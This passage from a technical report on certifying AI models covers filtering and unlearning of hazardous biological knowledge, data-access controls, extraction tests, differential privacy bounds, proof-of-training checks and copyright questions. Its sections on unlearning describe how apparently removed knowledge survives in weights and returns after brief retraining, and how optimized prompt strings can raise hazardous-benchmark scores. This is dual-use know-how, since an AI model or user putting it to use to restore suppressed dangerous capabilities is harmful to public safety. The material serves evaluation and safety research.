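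The comparison changed when half the training data was unlabelled. Filtering left a score of 0.85 on the removed subjects, while GRAM left 0.60, probably because a module already specialized in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

To test resistance to further training, Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject, around 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used. Both studies report that their models resist it, but a certifier could not treat the two findings as equivalent. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

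The trend with size also may not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Among the models in these studies whose sizes are public, the largest had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Filtering has to happen before training, so developers would like unlearning to remove knowledge from a finished model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out what real removal would require. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. In symbols,

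I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, and θ and U(θ) are the weights before and after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which is zero when the weights contain no information about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and asked it about another 157. Retraining could not have taught the model those 157, so any that came back must have survived in the weights. For knowledge from the original training, the model recovered at least 88 percent of its accuracy before unlearning with each of the three unlearning methods they used.

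Later experiments explain why a model can appear to have forgotten unwanted material. In one experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had already learned from Korean text and trained it to imitate the outputs of a model that had never seen any. The imitation was almost perfect. But when both models received further training in Korean, the imitator learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something that its outputs did not show. A second imitator, which started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any.

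This suggests applying unlearning and then training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. In small-scale tests of language and arithmetic, a less compute-intensive version of this method matched the resistance of a filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The result is promising, but the method is closer to training a new model than to repairing an old one.

Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on the forgotten images could rise from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent after further training that included none of them. A model that had never trained on those images stayed at 50 percent. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and concluded that most only suppress the information.

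Tests of unlearning can also be unfair to the method. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that some of them teach the model the very thing they are looking for. One well-known test places an optimized string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

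They estimate that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the answers the model got right, so the string could have supplied the answers itself. In their own experiment, a similar string raised a model's score on WMDP-Bio from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although that model had not undergone unlearning. They also found that training a model on facts about some invented authors improved its answers about other invented authors, because the questions shared hidden patterns.

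Running the same test on a model that never learned the material avoids both errors. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with two small language models and the birthplaces of invented people. One version of each model never learned the birthplaces of 48 of these people. In another version, Kaleem hid those birthplaces by freezing the lower layers, which still encoded them, and training only the upper layers to stop giving the answers. A sound test should distinguish the two versions.

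Questions alone could not do so, but two other tests could. One examines the model's internal states, and the other measures how much accuracy on some of the forgotten facts improves after further training on the rest. Kaleem then applied both tests to two common unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. In the table, 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The figures are for the larger model, except that the range for relearning in the first row covers both models.

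| Version of the model | Internal states, last layer | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden on purpose | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| After NPO | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| After RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The evidence against RMU is the clearest. After RMU, the model relearned the facts far more easily than a model that had never known them, even though they seemed to be gone from its internal states. The evidence against NPO is weaker, because values near 0.6 for only 48 people are not far from chance.

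Unlearning also left a trace in the output probabilities. A model trained without any information about a person should have no tendency to rank that person's true birthplace below other cities. After RMU, the larger model gave the correct answer a probability roughly 3,000 times lower, on average, than the model that had never learned it. After NPO, the gap was even larger. An unusually low probability for the correct answer can therefore be a sign that the knowledge is hidden.

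*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", concludes that if the deleted data also contributed to useful abilities, a model that has truly unlearned it must lose those abilities to the extent that a model retrained without the data would lack them. A developer who claims to have removed a subject without harming any related knowledge or ability should therefore expect closer questioning.

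### Controls on biological data

Some developers of AI models trained on genetic and protein sequences have left out data about certain viruses. Early evidence suggests that further training on such data undoes the effect of leaving it out. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a warning that others can do this further training as long as the data remains on the open web. It also quotes researcher Jaspreet Pannu, who says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous and have to make their best guess.

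Pannu is one of the scientists behind a proposal to control the data itself, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). It would sort pathogen data into levels by risk. Most biological data would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use the most sensitive data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) is a parallel proposal for the finished models. It sets out risk levels for the tools, criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, and ways to verify users' identities.

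Such restrictions could delay legitimate work when speed matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports graded access in general but asks how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Any such system would need a way to release data quickly in an emergency.

Data controls matter to a certifier because they affect how much further training an outsider could realistically do. A model that withstands 300 million tokens of training is better protected if few people can assemble that many suitable tokens. The controls would be most effective for unpublished data, since nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

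A test of a model's abilities cannot determine whether the law treats the model's weights as controlled technical data, so a developer needs legal advice on that point even if the model passes.

### A claim about capability

"This model contains no hazardous information" is as untestable as "the training data cannot be reconstructed", but the experiments on filtering and unlearning suggest a more specific claim. Let M be the model, and let R be a reference model of the same size and design, trained without the hazardous material. Let S(M, b) be the best score that testers can get from M on a set of questions after further training on b tokens. The claim is

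S(M, b) ≤ S(R, b) + m for every b from 0 to B

Here B is the largest amount of further training the certificate covers, and m is a small margin for measurement error. Both models must receive the same further training, so anything they learn from the test itself will raise both scores.

The margin determines how many questions the test needs. Suppose both models answer 30 percent of the questions correctly. If the two results are independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the true difference between them is about

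1.645 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With the 868 questions in the stricter WMDP-Bio set, this is 3.6 percentage points, which is larger than the whole effect of filtering in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. A margin of one point would take about 11,400 questions. Testing both models on the same questions should reduce the number somewhat, because they will tend to find the same ones difficult.

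Obtaining the reference model is the most expensive part. For a model that has undergone unlearning, R is a second model trained on filtered data, which costs as much to train as the first. If the developer filtered the data from the start, M is already an attempt at R, so it has to be compared with a model trained on more strictly filtered data. Developers could compare smaller models of several sizes and extend the trend, as Roland and colleagues did up to 5 billion parameters, but the certificate should then describe the result for the full-sized model as an estimate.

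A score well below the reference before any further training should count as a warning, given Kaleem's results, even though it satisfies the inequality.

A model that matches the reference can still be unsafe. A very capable model might work out dangerous answers from permitted sources, and the reference model would then do so too. The claim covers only what the excluded data would have added, so a regulator worried about the danger itself would also want a fixed maximum score. Experts would have to set that maximum by judging how much help a model with a given score could provide.

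With these choices made, a developer could certify, "We are 95 percent confident that this model, after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the specified kinds of text and without a search tool, scores at most one percentage point higher on the listed test than a model of the same size trained without the excluded material."

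## Issuing and judging a certificate

The issuer of a certificate has to match each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. For copyrighted text and personal data, the evidence will mostly be extraction tests, deduplication records, and bounds from differential privacy. For hazardous knowledge, the issuer needs capability tests instead.

| | Extraction test | Deduplication record | DP bound |
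|---|---|---|---|
| What it quantifies | How often stated prompts produce a protected text | How many copies the developer found and deleted | How much one unit of training data can raise the chance of any outcome |
| Protected unit | The passages or works tested | The passages or documents the search can match | The unit fixed before training, often a sequence of tokens |
| Attacker assumed | Someone limited to the stated prompts, settings and attempts | None | Anyone, using any method, with the weights in hand |
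| Access the assessor needs | A chat window at least; output probabilities or weights for a thorough test | The training data and the search logs | The training code, settings and logs, and the data to check for duplicates |
| Cost | About three hours on one graphics processor per book and model in the 200-book study | 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build a searchable index of OLMo 3's data | Much larger batches, and a model about as useful as an ordinary one from five years earlier |
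| How it fails | Somebody finds a better prompt | Altered copies and quotations stay in the data | The text appears in several units, or the code contains an error |

These kinds of evidence support one another. Without a record of duplicates, nobody can work out how far a differential privacy bound has weakened for a text that appears in several sequences. The record also shows which works had the most copies and so need the most thorough testing. If a test extracts a passage the developer thought it had deleted, the search for duplicates probably missed an altered copy.

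CNIL's method for providers combines evidence in a similar way. It lists signs that a model may hold personal data, including duplicates, rare records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without DP. A single sign can make attack tests necessary, but CNIL warns that a model with none of these signs may still have memorized training data.

### A completed certificate

In the earlier news-archive example, the model had a 0.1 percent chance on each attempt of producing a 50-token passage that gave a shopkeeper's name and address. The invented certificate below covers that passage. It identifies the model by a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code.

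| | |
|---|---|
| Issuer | An independent laboratory, which wrote the prompts and ran the tests |
| Claim | Ten plain requests about the bankruptcy, sent through the chat window, have at most a 5 percent chance of producing the passage with no more than five token edits |
| Model version | Version 2.1, with the hash of its weights; temperature 1; output filter and search tool switched off for testing |
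| Data record | The developer found four copies of the article, deleted three and trained on the fourth twice. It searched for exact 50-token matches and used MinHash. Altered copies may remain |
| Result for plain requests | 10 matches in 10,000 requests drawn at random from a published pool. The rate is below 0.17 percent with 95 percent confidence, so ten requests have at most a 1.7 percent chance of success |
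| Result for prompts quoting the article | 200 matches in 10,000 requests. Ten such requests would succeed about 18 percent of the time |
| Baseline | No matches in 10,000 requests about similar articles published after training |
| Mathematical bound | None. The developer did not use DP |
| Exclusions | Prompts that quote the article, automated attacks, answers that give the address in other words, fine-tuned versions, direct access to the weights, and text retrieved from the web |
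| Known failure | The model does not meet a limit of 1 percent over 10,000 requests |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights or a new kind of plain request breaks the limit |

The rule of three applies only when a test finds nothing. With ten matches, the upper limit is the rate at which ten or fewer would have only a 5 percent chance. If λ is the expected number of matches in the whole test, the limit solves

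Σₖ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k! = 0.05, for k from 0 to 10

The solution is about 17, or 0.17 percent of 10,000. With no matches, the equation reduces to e^(−λ) = 0.05, which gives the familiar value of about 3.

This certificate may be useful to the newspaper, but it should not reassure the shopkeeper, because the known failure is the one that matters under data protection law. To fix the failure, the developer could delete every record of the address and retrain the model. To show by sampling that the new model meets the stricter limit, the developer would need about three million requests with no disclosures, which would take 50 minutes at a thousand requests per second.

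DP could have helped too, provided that the address appeared in only one sequence and was hard to guess.

### Questions that expose a weak certificate

A certificate can be accurate in every line and still mislead. These questions find most of the gaps:

- Were the works sampled or chosen, and who chose them? A random sample can miss the few works a model has memorized, and a developer that chose its own could have picked obscure ones.
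- Did the tester examine the model or only the system? An output filter can hide what the weights hold.
- Does ε cover sequences or works? A limit for each sequence says little about a whole novel.
- Who held the weights? A tester who had only a chat window cannot confirm which version produced the answers. It is better for the tester to compute the hash and load that same file.
- Did the tester fix the plan in advance? Suppose a model leaks at a rate that lets it pass a test 5 percent of the time. A developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass, and could publish only that one.
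- What did the certifier assume about data it did not test?

CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple prompts extract some of the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital may stop testing there, but it then has to treat the reports as if they were as easy to extract as the public text. To claim that the reports are safer, it has to use stronger attacks. A certifier could apply the same rule to untested books.

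### Checking training claims without seeing all the data

A data record depends on the developer's honesty, and developers rarely let outsiders look through their training data. Sun and Zhang (2023), in *PoT*, propose a way round this called Proof of Training:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the training data and the weights without revealing either.
2. A trusted verifier, such as a government agency, checks proofs that the developer trained the model correctly on that data, and endorses the commitment.
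3. A rightsholder asks about a particular item. The developer replies with a short proof that the item is, or is not, in the committed data.

A developer can prove that an item is absent from a sorted list of the training items' hashes. In a simplified case, suppose the list is 14, 29, 53 and 78, and the rightsholder's item has the hash 41. The developer proves that 29 and 53 are neighbours in the list, so 41 cannot be there. A Merkle tree makes this practical. It combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, and anybody can check a proof against that final hash.

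Sun and Zhang tested the membership proofs on 50,000 small images. With one common type of hash, checking that 1,000 images were absent took 53 milliseconds. The proofs were right every time, whereas the best membership inference attack Sun and Zhang cite was right at most 63.7 percent of the time.

The protocol assumes that the verifier is trustworthy, that the developer releases the random seeds used in training, and that attackers don't have quantum computers. It also needs the proof of correct training in step 2, which is the hardest part for a large model and which the experiments did not test. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) considered full cryptographic proofs of training too slow to be practical.

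Copyright poses a more basic problem, because a hash matches only an exact copy. If the training data contained the shopkeeper's article with one comma moved, the developer could honestly prove that the original was absent, even if the model had memorized the article.

Choi and colleagues use spot checks instead of a full proof. The developer hands over its data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The assessor then makes three checks:

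1. The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. The assessor repeats the calculation. Changing a single character of the data would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot substitute another dataset afterwards.
2. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. For a sample of training items d, the assessor calculates

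   M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

   where W is a checkpoint. The value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.
3. The assessor repeats a few segments of the training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's checkpoints.

With a 1 percent sample of the data, the first two checks add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, the checks detected invented checkpoints, histories that combined two separate training runs, and data that the developer falsely claimed to have used.

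Undeclared data is harder to find, because the assessor cannot test the model on texts nobody has mentioned. Repeating a segment revealed extra computer code that made up 5 percent of the segment. But each segment held about 490 million tokens, so 5 percent is as much text as 230 novels, and a single novel would be about 0.02 percent. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

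The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance. The paper also leaves open whether the second check works on models trained with differential privacy (DP). It may not, since DP suppresses the signal the check relies on.

The developer still has to disclose everything to the assessor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to avoid this. The developer and assessor set up a group of computers that they both trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the assessor only hashes of its records. The data goes to the isolated computers, where the assessor's software checks it without showing it to anyone. The assessor could also use this setup to search for altered copies of protected works, which hashes alone cannot find.

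*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its questions for future research how to prove that a model was not trained on a given item. For now, spot checks can support a claim that the declared data makes up most of what the developer used, but they are poor evidence that the developer left out a particular book.

### Who could issue a certificate now

No established scheme seems to certify a limit on how much training text a model can reproduce, and the closest existing schemes certify something else.

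Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* covers a developer's right to use its training data. All of the data must be under contract for training, under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The same applies to any outside model the developer builds on or uses to generate data. The developer must check its suppliers' rights and record which data went into each training run. Developers apply in writing, and Fairly Trained reassesses them every year. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $6,500 in the first year.

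The requirements do not include an extraction test, so a model could qualify even if it can reproduce an entire licensed novel. A missing licence would disqualify a model even if it had memorized none of its training data.

A more thorough check of rights would be difficult at the scale of a leading model. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (Matulionyte, 2026) examines a proposal for a body that would inspect datasets in confidence and certify that the developer had cleared the rights. This would protect trade secrets and might work for small collections, but large ones can contain billions of items, many with no record of their author or current rights holder. Whether the rights have been cleared can also depend on the country, and only a court can settle a disputed exception. An extraction certificate avoids some of these difficulties, because the tester can measure how easily a passage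 can be extracted from the model without knowing who owns it.

**Security.** The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) last December. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and a companion document explains how to assess conformity. An assessor could use the standard to judge how well a company protects its model's weights. This protection matters for any certificate that covers only chat access, because someone who stole the weights could try to extract training data from them directly.

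AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the British standards body BSI, certification combines adversarial testing with BSI's audit of the company's policies and controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that the standard covers safeguards against data leaks, exposure of intellectual property and unauthorized training. These safeguards appear to concern mainly customers' data, so a buyer should not treat the certificate as evidence about books in the original training data.

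Under the method of CNIL, the French data protection authority, providers decide for themselves whether their model is anonymous and must be able to show the regulator why. CNIL does not issue certificates. The provider's file should describe the measures taken for each source of data, the attackers considered, from weakest to strongest, and the remaining risks. In most cases it should also include the results of attacks on the model. If the provider relies on a system to protect a model that is not anonymous, it must always test attacks on that system, and CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the provider's conclusion.

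The PANAME software should make such results easier to compare. CNIL and its partners planned to begin outside testing in April 2026 and publish the library in the autumn. They asked applicants whether they could provide internal values such as gradients, and the extra comparison models that some attacks require. The project would give providers common tests but would not set a pass mark.

An independent laboratory could therefore issue a certificate today, but only on its own authority, so a court or regulator would be free to ignore it.

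### Retesting and expiry

Fine-tuning produces a new model, and results for the original model do not carry over to it. This is a particular problem for published weights, which people modify, merge and release again. CNIL's *AI: the CNIL updates its traceability tool for open-weights AI models* (2026) describes software for tracing which of these models derive from which. A certificate should name the one set of weights it covers and exclude models derived from them.

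To retest a model, the developer can first recalculate the extraction probabilities of the passages that came closest to the limit, and repeat the full test if any has risen noticeably. This first check should also include some works that seemed safe, because fine-tuning can bring back text that earlier tests missed. The same applies after other large changes. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* explains that the ETSI standard expects organisations to treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security.

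Better attacks can also end a certificate when the model has not changed. It helps to know in advance how much improvement the result can withstand. In the shopkeeper's case, ten requests reach the 5 percent limit when the chance per request is

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.51 percent

This is three times the upper limit from the test. The claim would still be true if a new kind of plain request doubled the success rate, but it could be false if the rate quadrupled.

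A differential privacy (DP) bound also covers future attacks, but it does not hold if the developer later fine-tunes the model on the protected text without DP, or if an audit refutes the claimed ε.

CNIL expects providers to recheck their analysis regularly as attacks improve, and recommends giving users a way to report leaks. If someone extracts personal data, the provider must stop further exploitation and consider whether a data breach has occurred. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify CNIL within 72 hours. In serious cases, CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

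A provider may escape liability after a new attack if its original analysis was sufficient and well documented, the attack was unforeseeable, and the provider responded properly. This is a good reason to keep a dated list of the attacks known at the time of testing. An attack that researchers had already outlined would be hard to call unforeseeable, and CNIL wants providers to consider technology still in development.

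Letting a certificate expire does little once the model's weights are public, because anyone who has copied them can still use them. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore set a stricter limit from the start.

### What a certificate leaves open

Even a perfect result would not settle whether the developer was allowed to copy the training data. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters and unlearning cannot excuse earlier copying, even if the repaired model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model that never saw the work. The argument has several parts:

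- Infringement is complete as soon as someone makes an unlawful copy. Deleting the copy later may reduce the damages, just as returning stolen goods may reduce a thief's sentence, but the infringement still happened.
- The weights are a stable file. If anyone can recover the work from them by technical means, they remain a copy even when a filter hides it.
- A developer may have broken a licence or a website's terms, whatever copyright law allows.
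- The developer keeps the benefit of the training. Courts can order it to give up the resulting profits, and in the *Everalbum* case of 2021 an American regulator's remedy extended to the models themselves.

Whether the original copying was lawful can depend partly on what the model retains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the failure to extract more than fifty words counted in Meta's favour on fair use. In *Suno*, the Munich court refused to apply the text and data mining exception to works the model had memorized. A certificate showing that a model never memorized a work is therefore evidence about the training itself, and does not depend on any later repair.

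Utsunomiya and colleagues also assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright, though Advocate General Szpunar considers training generally permitted under the EU exception. Their claim that the weights remain a copy depends on someone being able to recover the work. If nobody can, that part of the argument fails, but the other parts may stand.

The reply is much weaker for a model that memorized a work and later unlearned it. The Munich court would probably regard the earlier weights as an infringing copy, even if the developer later changed them. An extraction test also cannot excuse the use of pirated books. Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* denied the company summary judgment over its pirated library.

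They propose that developers keep frequent checkpoints, so that they can return to a point before the model saw an unauthorized source and train again without it. This would truly remove the source, but it would often be expensive. If a novel's 105 sequences are scattered at random through the training data, the first will appear, on average, after about 1 percent of the run, so the developer would have to repeat the other 99 percent. The spot checks proposed by Choi and colleagues require this kind of random order. A developer could reduce the retraining by leaving doubtful sources until the end, but Wei and colleagues found that models memorize more of what they see late in training.

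A certificate about the model also doesn't cover text that a chatbot retrieves from the web, such as the shopkeeper's article on the newspaper's own site. The separate test with the search tool on is easier in one respect, because the software has the retrieved page and can compare every answer with it.
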